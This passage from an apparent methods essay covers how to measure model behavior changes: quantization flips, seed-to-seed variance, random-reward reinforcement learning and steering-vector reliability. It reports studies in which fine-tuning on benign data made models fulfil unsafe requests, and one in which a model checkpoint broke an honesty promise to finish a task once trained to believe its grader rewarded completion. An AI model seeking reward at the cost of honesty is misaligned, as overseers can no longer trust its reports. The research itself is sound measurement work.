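One of the paper's researchers conceded the point about the broken model. On the other point, the researcher replied that the ratio describes the make-up of errors, and that other measures are needed to count them. The researcher added that a model whose rare failures differ from one attempt to the next is still much better than one that keeps pursuing the same wrong outcome. That is plausible, but the ratio alone doesn't show whether failures are rare.

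The term "incoherence" caused some of the trouble, because people ordinarily call an agent incoherent when its plans break down, whereas the experiments measured whether repeated attempts fail in the same way. A reply from the paper's side, below RobertM's post, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. RobertM also objected that in most of the experiments on model size, coherence stayed the same or increased. The revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues calls the relationship between coherence and intelligence inconsistent, which fits the evidence better than the paper's emphasis on settings where larger models did worse.

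The result on reasoning length is more robust, but its cause is unclear. According to *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a short chain of plausible reasoning can probably justify fewer of the options than a long one. Short attempts at a question would then agree with each other more, regardless of the model. This leaves the correlation intact, but comparing attempts above and below the median length can't show that long reasoning makes a model erratic.

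Variance also combines failures with different causes. A model may lose track of an instruction that appeared thousands of tokens earlier, or act without looking up a fact it needed. Both increase variance, but repeating the instruction just before the decision should fix only the first. Some variation is not a failure, since a request for a short story has many good answers and a good poker player bluffs at random.

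Hägele and colleagues state that their method is limited by its need for a right answer. When they removed the options from the safety questions and let the models answer freely, they could measure only how much the answers varied. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, argues that the method therefore misses a model that stays consistent and passes its tests while its answers gradually move away from the truth. This objection holds where nobody has written down the right answers, but it is too strong where a test covers the subject, because comparing the model with its earlier version would reveal the drift as rising bias.

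### Counting flips

Collecting thirty answers to every question takes a lot of computation. Researchers can instead ask both models each question once and list the *flips*, the items on which their answers differ. They can use *quantization* to see what flips look like when nobody is trying to change a model's behavior. Quantization rounds a model's weights to fewer bits to save memory. A weight stored in 4 bits instead of 16, for example, can take only 16 possible values.

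The term "flips" comes from Dutta and colleagues, who in 2024 compared six rounding schemes on seven tests. Accuracy moved by 2 points at most, yet up to 13.6 percent of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They left out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have added 20 to 40 percent to the count on multiple-choice tests. In *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), Rababah, Qamar and colleagues tested models at precisions from 8 bits down to 2 and found that behavior usually shifted even where accuracy held steady.

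In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (November 2026) examined *reward models*, which score answers so that a program can choose between them or train another model on them. They rounded a reward model with a billion parameters to a 4-bit format called NF4. Its accuracy at picking the better answer in 2,985 pairs only fell from 88.41 to 88.38 percent, but 119 decisions flipped, 60 from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right.

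McNemar's test compares the number of flips in each direction. If each flip is equally likely to go either way, the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about the square root of their sum, here √119, or 10.9. The observed difference is 1, the smallest an odd number of flips allows. But this proves little, because by the same arithmetic the result is compatible with a true change in accuracy anywhere between −0.75 and +0.68 points.

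The even split was also unusual. Shewale and colleagues tabulate 24 combinations of reward model and rounding method, and every one has more flips for the worse than for the better. In 15 of them, the difference is still significant after correcting for the number of tests. Rounding isn't intended to push a model's judgments in any direction, but it usually lowers accuracy a little.

Scatter here means variation across test items. Rounding the same weights by the same rule gives the same result every time, so a second attempt would flip mostly the same decisions. A person whose question is among the 60 would see the same loss each time.

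### Flips when nobody has changed the model

Some flips would occur even if the engineers compared the base model with itself. If a model samples its tokens at random and answers a question correctly with probability p, two attempts will disagree about correctness with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 18 percent when p is 90 percent, and 50 percent when p is 50 percent. So before the company interprets the flips between its two models, it should run the base model twice and count the flips between those runs.

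Studies of quantization mostly avoid this randomness by always taking the option with the highest score. Even then, identical weights can give different answers. Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits and sometimes reverse a near tie between options.

In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) measured how often a model's decisions flip when it is run differently or its weights are rounded. They put the same 2,400 decisions to Clef-flash and Clef, models with 9 and 27 billion parameters that choose one option from a fixed set. Without changing how the weights were stored, they restarted the server, switched to other software for running the model, processed several requests together, and swapped the code for one step of the calculation. These changes flipped 0 to 0.92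 percent of decisions. Rounding the weights to 8 bits flipped 0.88 to 2.12 percent, and rounding them to 4 bits flipped 3.50 to 5.79 percent.

The 4-bit results are well above this *noise floor*, but the smallest 8-bit ones aren't. The floor also varies between models and even between restarts. Three launches of the same 4-bit version of Clef differed from one another on 4, 22 and 22 decisions, so comparing only the closest pair would have underestimated the floor by a factor of more than five. Compared with the original model, though, the three launches flipped 137, 139 and 137 decisions, so restarting barely changed the total even though it changed some of the decisions that flipped.

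Changing two things at once makes it hard to separate their effects. When Blagojevich and Sunderland rounded Clef-flash to 8 bits and also switched software, 47 decisions flipped, fewer than the 51 from rounding alone, because some of the flips cancelled out. The company should therefore run the base and fine-tuned models on the same software and restart each more than once.

### Why the two directions are hard to compare

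It is tempting to read equal numbers of flips in each direction as scatter, and a surplus in one direction as a directional effect. The rule is a fair start, but it ignores the fact that a model usually has many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. The table compares flips with the number of answers that could have flipped that way. (NVFP4, FP4 and Q4_K_M are further 4-bit formats. The percentages in the last two columns follow from the counts and the original accuracy.)

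| Model and format | Flips for the worse | Flips for the better | Change in accuracy (points) | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 1 billion parameters, NF4 | 60 | 59 | −0.03 | 2% | 17% |
| Reward model, 0.6 billion, FP4 | 265 | 101 | −5.49 | 10% | 27% |
| Clef, 27 billion, Q4_K_M | 436 | 430 | −0.02 | 2% | 8% |
| Clef-flash, 9 billion, NVFP4 | 769 | 472 | −0.95 | 3% | 8% |

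In every row, wrong answers were more likely to become right than right answers were to become wrong. Wrong answers tend to have smaller margins, as Dutta and colleagues found, so this difference doesn't mean that rounding pulls models toward the truth. On Clef-flash, questions where the original model gave its top option a probability below 0.7 made up 16 percent of the test but at least 86 percent of the flips under every rounding scheme.

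As in the earlier calculation with two-option questions, right answers outnumber wrong ones, which favors flips for the worse, but wrong answers change more easily, which favors flips for the better. Dutta and colleagues were at first puzzled that the two directions could balance, because a changed answer on a four-option test has three ways to be wrong. They explain the balance partly by how easily wrong answers change, and partly by the remaining options not being equally likely, so that a wrong answer that changes becomes the right one more than a third of the time.

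A better comparison accounts for how close each decision was. Suppose the base model gets 800 test questions right and 200 wrong, and that 100 of the right answers and 60 of the wrong ones were close calls. If a directionless disturbance reverses 30 percent of close calls and no other answers, the engineers should expect 30 flips for the worse and 18 for the better. If they observe those numbers, accuracy has fallen by 1.2 points, but nothing suggests that the intervention favors wrong answers. If they instead observe 24 flips each way, the intervention may be favoring right answers even though accuracy hasn't changed.

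McNemar's test can't tell whether a change pushed the model toward wrong answers or disturbed its answers evenly across an uneven set of questions. With ten times as many questions, 300 flips from right to wrong against 180 from wrong to right would be highly significant. That result would correctly show a fall in accuracy, which is a directional effect, but either cause could have produced it.

The increase in the company's warnings easily passes the stricter comparison. The number of answers with a warning rose from 200 to 325 out of 500, or from 40 to 65 percent. Random flipping would also have raised the total, since more answers lacked a warning than had one. But if 150 answers gained a warning and 25 lost one, random flipping would have had to change half of the 300 answers without a warning. At that rate, it would also have removed about 100 warnings from the other 200 answers, not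 25. Unless the answers without a warning were much easier to flip, the fine-tuning has pushed the model toward caution.

### Whether rounding is really directionless

To serve as a model of directionless change, quantization should add only random noise to the margins between options. To test this, Shewale and colleagues assumed that rounding adds a random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ to the margin m between two answers, so that a decision flips with probability Φ(−|m|/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A decision whose margin equals σ would flip 16 percent of the time, and one with twice that margin would flip 2 percent of the time.

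The formula gets the general pattern right. In all 30 combinations of reward model and rounding method tested, at least 89 percent of flips had margins below 2σ. But the formula predicted too many flips in every combination, typically by 20 to 45 percent. Most of the excess was in flips from right to wrong, so right decisions survived rounding more often than they would have under plain noise. For models that write out a verdict instead of a score, the formula sometimes predicted too few flips.

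Other work suggests that rounding does more than add noise. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite a study by Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama in which, across 16 models, quantization shrank margins roughly in proportion to their size. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a small decision model in which rounding instead lowered every margin by about the same amount and added noise that grew as the number of bits fell. Felicio, however, found that standard compression methods disturb margins much as an arbitrary push of the same size would. Reducing the leading option's margin makes a model less decided but doesn't by itself favor any particular kind of answer, so rounding can have a systematic effect without a behavioral direction.

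Individual models can still shift in one direction. Shewale and colleagues gave reward models 1,260 mathematics problems, each with one correct solution and three wrong but persuasive ones. In one family of models, NF4 rounding caused 73 flips for the worse and 35 for the better. In another family, it caused 13 for the worse and 41 for the better, which made those models harder to fool. Both splits are far too uneven to be chance, so the rounding had a directional effect on each family for these problems, but the effect on one family could not be predicted from the effect on the other.

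How much a flip matters depends on how the decision is used. Shewale and colleagues had the billion-parameter reward model and its rounded copy, which were only 0.03 points apart, each pick the best of 64 solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. They picked different solutions on 50.3 percent of the problems, partly because of ties for first place, but the final answers differed on only 4.5 percent. The rounding would therefore matter more to someone who reads the working than to someone who only needs the final answer.

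## Training again: how much a fine-tuned model depends on the random seed

The engineers have to train again to learn what the same recipe would produce next time. Computers produce "random" numbers by a fixed calculation that starts from a number called the *seed*. Repeating the training with only the seed changed shows how much of the first result was due to chance.

### What the seed decides

In ordinary fine-tuning, the seed sets the order of the training examples. The order matters because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. With LoRA, the seed also sets some starting values. LoRA adds the product of two small matrices to a weight matrix. One of the two usually starts at zero and the other at random numbers. Their product is then zero, so the model is unchanged at the start, but its first steps depend on the random matrix.

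Reinforcement learning adds another source of randomness, because the model produces its own training material. It writes several answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. A different seed leads to different answers, so two runs soon train on different texts.

The shift that the engineers measure in training run r has three parts:

measured shift = D + u_r + e_r

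D is the average shift that the recipe would produce over many seeds, u_r is this run's chance deviation from that average, and e_r is the error from using a limited number of prompts and answers. More prompts and the paired comparison described earlier both reduce e_r but don't change u_r. A single run only lets us estimate the sum of D and u_r, and no test on its answers can separate them. A claim about the recipe therefore also requires an estimate of σ, the between-run standard deviation, which measures the typical size of u_r.

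### A direction that repeats and a size that doesn't

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied a case close to the company's. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on versions of two general-purpose datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, that had no safety-related questions. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five seeds, saved a copy after each of five passes through the data, and gave every copy 440 unsafe requests. Their harmfulness score is the share of these requests that a model fulfilled.

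Fine-tuning raised harmfulness substantially in all four combinations, but by different amounts. The score varied most across seeds for Llama after four passes through Dolly, from 0.73 to 0.82. Part of that range comes from the models sampling their answers at random. With 440 requests, sampling gives each score a standard deviation of at most 0.02, and the scores of five models that differed only in their sampled answers would typically span less than 0.05. Most of the 0.09 range therefore probably comes from training, although the widest of many ranges is bound to be somewhat exaggerated.

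Agreement in sign is weaker evidence than it looks. If increases and decreases were equally likely, five runs would all agree in sign 6 percent of the time, and three runs 25 percent. The result is convincing because the increases were also large compared with the differences between seeds.

Differences between seeds can hide a smaller effect, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. They had fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks comparing datasets and training schedules, mostly using single runs. Then they retrained one version of a Qwen model with three seeds. It scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent on the same questions, with no random sampling of answers. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had written down.

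The estimated spread between runs is about twice the sampling error of the test, which is ±3.4 points for 1,000 questions. So a paper that reports one run, with an error bar based on the number of questions, leaves out the larger source of uncertainty.

The low-scoring run also behaved quite differently from the others. It scored 36 percent on logic, compared with 54 and 56 for the others, and left out the requested answer line 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 and 10. In one model, changing only the seed cut the share of true statements it classified correctly from 84.7 to 17.3 percent, because it tended to answer "unknown" instead. Its performance on the other two kinds of statement didn't change.

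The seed matters much less when the effect is large. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents that made opposite claims about what its grader rewards. They then gave both copies a task that forced a choice between finishing the work and keeping a promise to be honest. A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87 percent of the time after documents in which the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent after documents in which it rewarded honesty. This 78-point gap is far larger than the differences between seeds in the other experiments. For an earlier checkpoint, the rates were 40 and 24 percent, and repeated runs matter more when the gap is only 16 points.

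The two-sided design also cancels side effects that both copies share, because it compares the copies with each other. For example, both copies of the early checkpoint broke the promise much less often than the checkpoint did before fine-tuning, possibly because all the documents drew attention to honesty.

### Effects that don't keep their sign

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model that decides whether to speak or stay silent in a group conversation. The model reasons in writing before it decides. To test whether the content of that reasoning affects the decision, they cut the reasoning off halfway or replaced it with neutral filler, then counted the decisions that changed. In the base model, filler changed 40.3 percent of decisions and the cut changed 27.7 percent. The difference of 12.6 percentage points measures how much the first half of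 the reasoning contributed.

They then trained with two rewards, using three seeds for each. One reward was for correct decisions only, and the other added a bonus when the decision depended on the reasoning.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, also used three seeds when they fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They tested the models for 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by the wording of a choice. Each score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no bias. The table shows how some results in these studies varied.

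| Measure | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos: average score (%) | 76.2 | 68.7 | 76.4 |
| Same models: length of reasoning (words) | 132 | 148 | 152 |
| Mendi and Bent: dependence on reasoning, accuracy reward | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| Dependence on reasoning, reward with bonus | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 |
| Itzhak and colleagues: OLMo, framing effect | +0.66 | +0.32 | +0.60 |
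| OLMo, status-quo bias | −0.53 | −0.44 | +0.27 |
| OLMo, endowment effect | −0.49 | −0.49 | −0.66 |

With the accuracy reward, the dependence on reasoning changed sign between seeds, yet the effect was statistically significant in each run. Someone who had trained only the second model would have reported a negative effect with a p-value of 0.0015. That p-value comes from McNemar's test on individual decisions, which accounts for e_r but not u_r. Mendi and Bent conclude that the unit of comparison should be the training run, not the test item. When runs are compared, the averages for the two rewards, 0.029 and 0.084, are only about one standard error apart.

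Whether a sign repeats can also depend on what the models are compared with. All six trained models score below the base model's 0.126, so the change from the base model is negative every time. This suggests that reinforcement learning made the reasoning matter less under either reward. The evidence is weaker than six independent results, because any error in the base model's score affects all six comparisons.

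Among the cognitive biases, the framing effect stayed positive but was twice as large with one seed as with another, and the status-quo bias changed sign. The same three models all scored 45 or 46 percent on a general knowledge test. The sign of an effect is often more stable than its size, but the stability of both depends on the behavior.

The averages over seeds partly matched the pattern in the published versions of the two models, which other developers had fine-tuned on the same data or a larger version of it. The averages correlated with the published models' scores at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, which accounts for only about a quarter and a third of the variation. But each published model is a single run, so chance also affected its scores. The direction also agreed in more than two-thirds of cases, by a criterion that allows for differences too small to be significant.

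The endowment effect is an exception. It was strongly negative in all three OLMo runs, but the published model scored −0.01. This may be because Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, while the published model was fully fine-tuned. Even an effect that repeats across seeds may disappear after a seemingly minor change to the training recipe.

### How many runs it takes

Suppose the company wants to know whether a second dataset makes its model more cautious than the first, and the true difference is Δ. If the engineers train n models on each dataset, each average has a variance of σ²/n, so the difference has a variance of 2σ²/n. The earlier formula for the number of questions then becomes a formula for the number of runs per dataset:

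n = 2 × (1.96 + z)² × σ² / Δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent significance level. The value of z is 0.84 for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference and 1.28 for a 90 percent chance. If the difference equals one between-run standard deviation, so that Δ = σ, then

80 percent: n = 2 × 2.80² ≈ 16

90 percent: n = 2 × 3.24² ≈ 21

These figures assume that the engineers know σ. If they estimate it from the same runs and use a t-test, the figures become 17 and 23. Comparing one recipe with the base model takes fewer runs, because the base model is fixed and adds no variation from training. That removes the factor of 2 and lowers the figures to 10 and 13, again with a t-test.

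Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed, so small effects quickly become impractical to detect. With σ at 4.4 points, Kirouane and Petrocheilos would have needed about 11 runs per version to detect their largest single-run effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. Even those numbers are uncertain, because three runs give a poor estimate of σ. Its 95 percent interval goes from 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the 6.3-point effect could require anything from 3 to about 400 runs per version. The one accuracy effect that survived, 6.9 points between two types of recipe, came from a comparison across 15 separately trained models.

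Large effects need far fewer runs. A difference of four standard deviations can usually be detected with three runs in each group, which is why a handful of seeds was enough to show that harmless data can make a model less safe.

### Rewarding a model at random

Repeated runs show that a fine-tuning recipe has a consistent effect, but not which part of the recipe causes it. Fraser and colleagues therefore also used the same procedure to train Llama on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions, which gave it little new to learn. Harmfulness ended up only slightly above the base model's, and on Dolly it fell after the first pass. The content or format of the datasets' own answers evidently caused most of the increase in harmfulness in the earlier runs.

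In reinforcement learning, a natural counterpart is to keep the procedure and replace the rewards with coin flips. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Spurious Rewards*, using a common method for training models on mathematics. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and each answer normally gets a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The program subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, so rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 become +1, −1, +1 and −1. Training then makes the first and third answers more probable and the other two less probable.

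Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards decided by coin flips raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, by 21.4 points from 49.4 percent, even though a right answer was as likely to get +1 as −1. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Coins that came up 1 with a probability of 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 also raised accuracy. But Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

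Much of the gain seems to come from the Qwen model's existing tendency to write Python code. Before training, it wrote code in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run the code, and it was right 60.9 percent of the time with code and 28.0 percent without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6 percent. If both accuracies had stayed the same, this increase alone would have added about 10 points, nearly half the gain. Making the model begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python" added 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points.

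The size of the gain also depends on the base model's accuracy, which is disputed. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the base model with better prompting. Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a blog post about the paper, reports that critics put the base model's accuracy at 64.3 percent instead of 49.4. Measured from 64.3 percent, the gain from random rewards would be only about 6.5 points.

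### How coin flips could push in one direction

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to *clipping*, a safety limit in the training method. Within one round of updates, training stops raising a token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.6 can rise to 0.72, while one at 0.01 can only rise to 0.012. Rare tokens also hit the limit sooner. According to this explanation, random rewards push all tokens up and down equally, but the limit cuts off more of the upward pushes on rare ones, so the model drifts toward what it already tended to do. Qwen already tended to write code, which happened to help.

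When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the steady rise disappeared, and runs with different seeds improved or got worse by chance. If they are right, clipping turned random variation between training runs into a consistent effect in one direction.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment and found nearly the opposite. In their runs, accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary random pushes were at least 17 times larger than the correction it made. That difference in size doesn't rule out the explanation, because random pushes partly cancel. Their sum grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the sum of pushes in a constant direction grows in proportion to the number of steps. Constant pushes 17 times smaller would add up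 to as much after 17², or 289, steps, and Shao and colleagues trained for 300. The conflicting results with and without clipping are a more serious problem for the explanation.

Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because most of their answers are right, so random rewards do less damage. If n_c of G answers are right, correct rewards give those answers a combined credit of n_c(G − n_c)/G above the group average. Rewards assigned by coin flip lose all of that credit on average. With 16 answers, the expected loss is 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when 14 are right, and the loss also varies less when 14 are right. This explains why strong models fluctuate less during training. It doesn't explain why they improve, because the expected credit under random rewards is zero at any level of accuracy.

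Memorization is another possible explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, reconstructed the rest in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen model had probably seen many of the problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that on newly generated calculations, correct rewards improved the Qwen model steadily, while random rewards brought marginal and unstable gains at best. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that training contaminated models with uninformative rewards made the answers more predictable to the model but the problems less predictable, as one would expect if it were retrieving stored answers.

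Chen and colleagues object that a distilled Llama model (one trained on a stronger model's outputs) also gained, while a smaller Qwen model that may have seen the problems did not. The smaller model is a fair counterexample to the claim that memory alone is enough to cause a gain. The Llama result is weaker evidence, because they also report that both its base model and the model it learned from showed signs of having seen MATH-500. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open, since the experiments used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

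None of the explanations supports treating random input as harmless, because the training method, the model's habits and the test questions can all turn it into a consistent change. If we compared the Qwen model only with its base version, we would attribute a 29.1-point gain on MATH-500 to correct rewards, but their advantage over random rewards was 7.7 points. Even this smaller difference doesn't cleanly measure what correct rewards contribute, because the two kinds of training worked partly in different ways. With correct rewards, the model first used code more often, then less often as it got better at reasoning in words.

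The control therefore has to start from the same base model and use the same test as the real training, ideally with several seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos included such a control when they used reinforcement learning to repair their Greek model. Training with correct rewards cut the share of replies without the requested answer line from 24 to 2.5 percent, while the share stayed flat in the control, which used random rewards.

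## Steering tested input by input

A steering vector is easier to examine than a fine-tuned model because engineers can switch it on and off. They can measure its effect on each prompt separately and count how often it shifts the model's behavior in the intended direction. Researchers who did this found that vectors with a clear average effect often shifted behavior in the wrong direction on about a third of the prompts.

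### The effect on a single prompt

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used questions with two possible answers, one that shows a trait and one that doesn't. A question about short-sightedness, for example, might offer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. Their measure is built on *logits*, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them to probabilities:

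m = logit(answer that shows the trait) − logit(other answer)

When m is 0, the two answers are equally likely. When m is 2, the answer that shows the trait is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. Shifts too small to change the answer show up in m but not in a count of answers. Computing m involves no random sampling, so a second run on the same prompt gives almost exactly the same value, and chance in picking tokens can't explain why a vector raises m on one prompt and lowers it on another.

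To see how m depends on the dose, Tan and colleagues measured it at seven doses from −1.5 to 1.5, where a negative dose subtracts the vector. They fitted a straight line to the results and called its slope the *steerability*. With only three doses, −1, 0 and 1, the slope is simply half the difference between the two ends. Suppose the company's engineers build a caution vector and try it on three prompts:

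| Prompt | m at dose −1 | m at dose 0 | m at dose 1 | Slope | Change from dose 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing two medicines | −1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Signing a lease | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Lending money to a friend | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | +0.8 | −0.4 |

The average slope is +0.7. Fitting one line to the averaged values of m gives the same number, so a report based on averages would show that the vector works but would not show that it fails on the lease prompt. The lease prompt is an *anti-steerable sample*, an input on which the vector moves behavior opposite to the intended direction. The prompt about lending money is anti-steerable by only one of the definitions in use. Tan and colleagues look at the slope, which is positive for this prompt, but a user would notice that adding the vector makes the answer less cautious.

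A slope is also meaningful only where the curve is roughly straight. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered a model's free-form answers at doses from 1 to 20 and had another model score them. The trait usually strengthened up to a low or moderate dose and then weakened, while coherence fell throughout. A line fitted to the whole range would slope downward for most of the personas they tried, including ones that steering can produce quite well at a small dose.

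### How often the vector pushes the wrong way

Tan and colleagues tested 40 datasets, most of them collections of 1,000 questions about one trait, such as a desire for power or an interest in music. They built each vector from 40 percent of the questions and tested it on another 50 percent, using Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, two small models that are now old. The slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets nearly half the inputs were anti-steerable. The slopes formed a single broad cluster for some traits, but for others, including short-sightedness, they formed two clusters far apart, one of which was sometimes negative.

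Part of this variation came from the layout of the questions. Suppose a vector adds 0.5 to the gap in favor of the trait but also adds 1.5 to whichever answer is labeled B. The gap then rises by 2.0 when B is the answer that shows the trait and falls by 1.0 when A is. If the two cases are equally common, the average change is still +0.5, even though the gap falls on half the prompts. Tan and colleagues assigned the letters at random when they built the vectors, which should have cancelled any preference for one letter. They still found that the letter of the trait's answer, or whether that answer was "Yes" or "No", explained much of the variance in some datasets, though little in others. The favored letter differed between datasets, so no single correction would work for all of them.

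This variation counts as scatter across prompts, but it has a cause and will recur. Traits that were easy to steer in Llama also tended to be easy to steer in Qwen (rank correlation 0.77), which again suggests that the behavior and its questions matter more than the quirks of a particular model.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested whether better training pairs would solve the problem by comparing seven ways of writing them. In the standard format, the two prompts of a pair differ only in the answer at the end. The other six formats add an instruction, five worked examples, or both before the question, with or without the final answer. For each of 36 datasets of the same kind, the team built a vector from 250 pairs in each format and tested it on 500 questions at a dose of 1.

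All seven formats had a positive average effect, and none was clearly best. Depending on the format, between 29 and 43 percent of the test questions moved the wrong way. The range for individual datasets was from 3 to 50 percent. Since a vector that moved prompts up and down equally often would score 50, some of these vectors were useless. (Whether the better ones do more than a random vector would is a matter for placebo controls.)

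If the effects were normally distributed, 29 percent going the wrong way would mean that the standard deviation across questions was 1.8 times the average effect, and 43 percent would mean 5.7 times. Even at 43 percent, the average over 500 questions would be about four standard errors above zero. A vector can therefore have a highly significant average effect and still be almost as likely to work the wrong way as the right way for any one user.

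Increasing the dose is a poor remedy for inputs that barely respond to steering. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts hardly responded at ordinary doses. A dose of 8 almost always moved the gap, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic.

Whether a question is anti-steerable, meaning that it moves the wrong way when steered, depends on the vector as well as the question. Vectors from different formats tended to succeed on the same datasets, with many correlations above 0.8. Across individual questions, the correlations were much more mixed, and the vectors built from five worked examples often correlated negatively with the others.

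### Directional agreement

The engineers would like to know whether a vector will be reliable before they test it on hundreds of questions. Braun and colleagues found a forecast in the training pairs, and Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis that extends their work, analyzed why it succeeds. The calculation of *directional agreement* has four steps:

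1. For each training pair, subtract the activations for the answer without the trait from the activations for the answer with it. Call the difference δ_i.
2. Average these differences to get the steering vector v.
3. Compute the cosine between each difference and the vector, cos(δ_i, v) = (δ_i · v) / (|δ_i| |v|). It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.
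4. Average the cosines.

Suppose again that the activations consist of two numbers. For formality, half the training pairs give a difference of (4.8, 1.4) and half give (4.8, −1.4). The average is (4.8, 0), and its cosine with every difference is 0.96. For caution, the pairs about medicines give (1.4, 4.8) and the pairs about leases give (1.4, −4.8). Every difference has length 5 in both cases, but for caution the large second numbers cancel. The average is (1.4, 0), which is less than a third as long as the formality vector, and its mean cosine with the differences is only 0.28.

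That vector is weak, but it points slightly in the right direction for every prompt. If 60 percent of the pairs are about medicines instead, the average becomes (1.4, 0.96), whose cosine is 0.77 with the medicine differences and −0.31 with the lease differences. If a prompt becomes more cautious only when its activations move along its own difference, this vector will make answers about leases less cautious. Directional agreement has risen to 0.34, but 40 percent of the prompts are now anti-steerable.

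In these examples, the mean cosine equals the length of the vector divided by the length of a single difference (1.4/5 = 0.28). This holds whenever the differences are equally long, because the parts that cancel in the average shorten the vector. Braun measured the inverse ratio, the average length of a difference divided by the length of the vector. It was near 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable, which corresponds to cosines of about 0.5 and below 0.25. Even the best vectors therefore average over differences that point in widely varying directions.

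Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement was associated with larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable samples. The lengths of the differences had a similar relative spread in steerable and unsteerable datasets. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable mainly because the differences point in inconsistent directions, rather than because prompts need different steering strengths.

Directional agreement comes out too high when there are few pairs, for the same reason squared averages do: each difference is part of the average it is compared with. With n pairs, pure noise would give a mean cosine of about 1/√n, or 0.06 for 250 pairs and 0.32 for ten. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, avoid this bias by averaging the cosines between differences from separate pairs. They use this average to choose where to steer. Searching only the 15 layers with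 the highest agreement took about 40 percent fewer trials to come within 5 percent of the best result.

### Separation, and whether the output can use it

The separation between activations with and without the trait may also predict how well steering works, but the evidence looks contradictory. Bas and Novak compared separation with steering success for 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B, from personality traits to imitations of Marie Curie, and found a correlation of −0.045. With 50 behaviors, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so a strong positive relationship is very unlikely. But Braun found that greater separation predicted larger effects and fewer anti-steerable samples.

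The two measures of separation differ. Braun's is the *discriminability index*, which projects the activations onto the steering vector's direction and divides the distance between the two averages by the spread around them:

d′ = |mean with trait − mean without| / (typical standard deviation)

If the averages are 4 apart, d′ is 4 when the standard deviation is 1 and only 0.5 when it is 8. Bas and Novak used the raw distance, which is 4 in both cases. They describe this distance inconsistently, once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in trait scores. They also measured success differently, taking the average trait score of the steered answers without subtracting the score before steering, so steering can seem to succeed on a trait that the model shows anyway. Their result is a good reason not to rely on raw distance, but it isn't much evidence against d′.

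Separation along some other direction is much less informative. When Braun also looked for the directions that best divide the two sets of activations, even the least steerable datasets separated almost completely. This is unsurprising, because each dataset had only 1,000 activations, each with 4,096 numbers. With more dimensions than points, a flat boundary can nearly always divide the points perfectly, whatever their labels.

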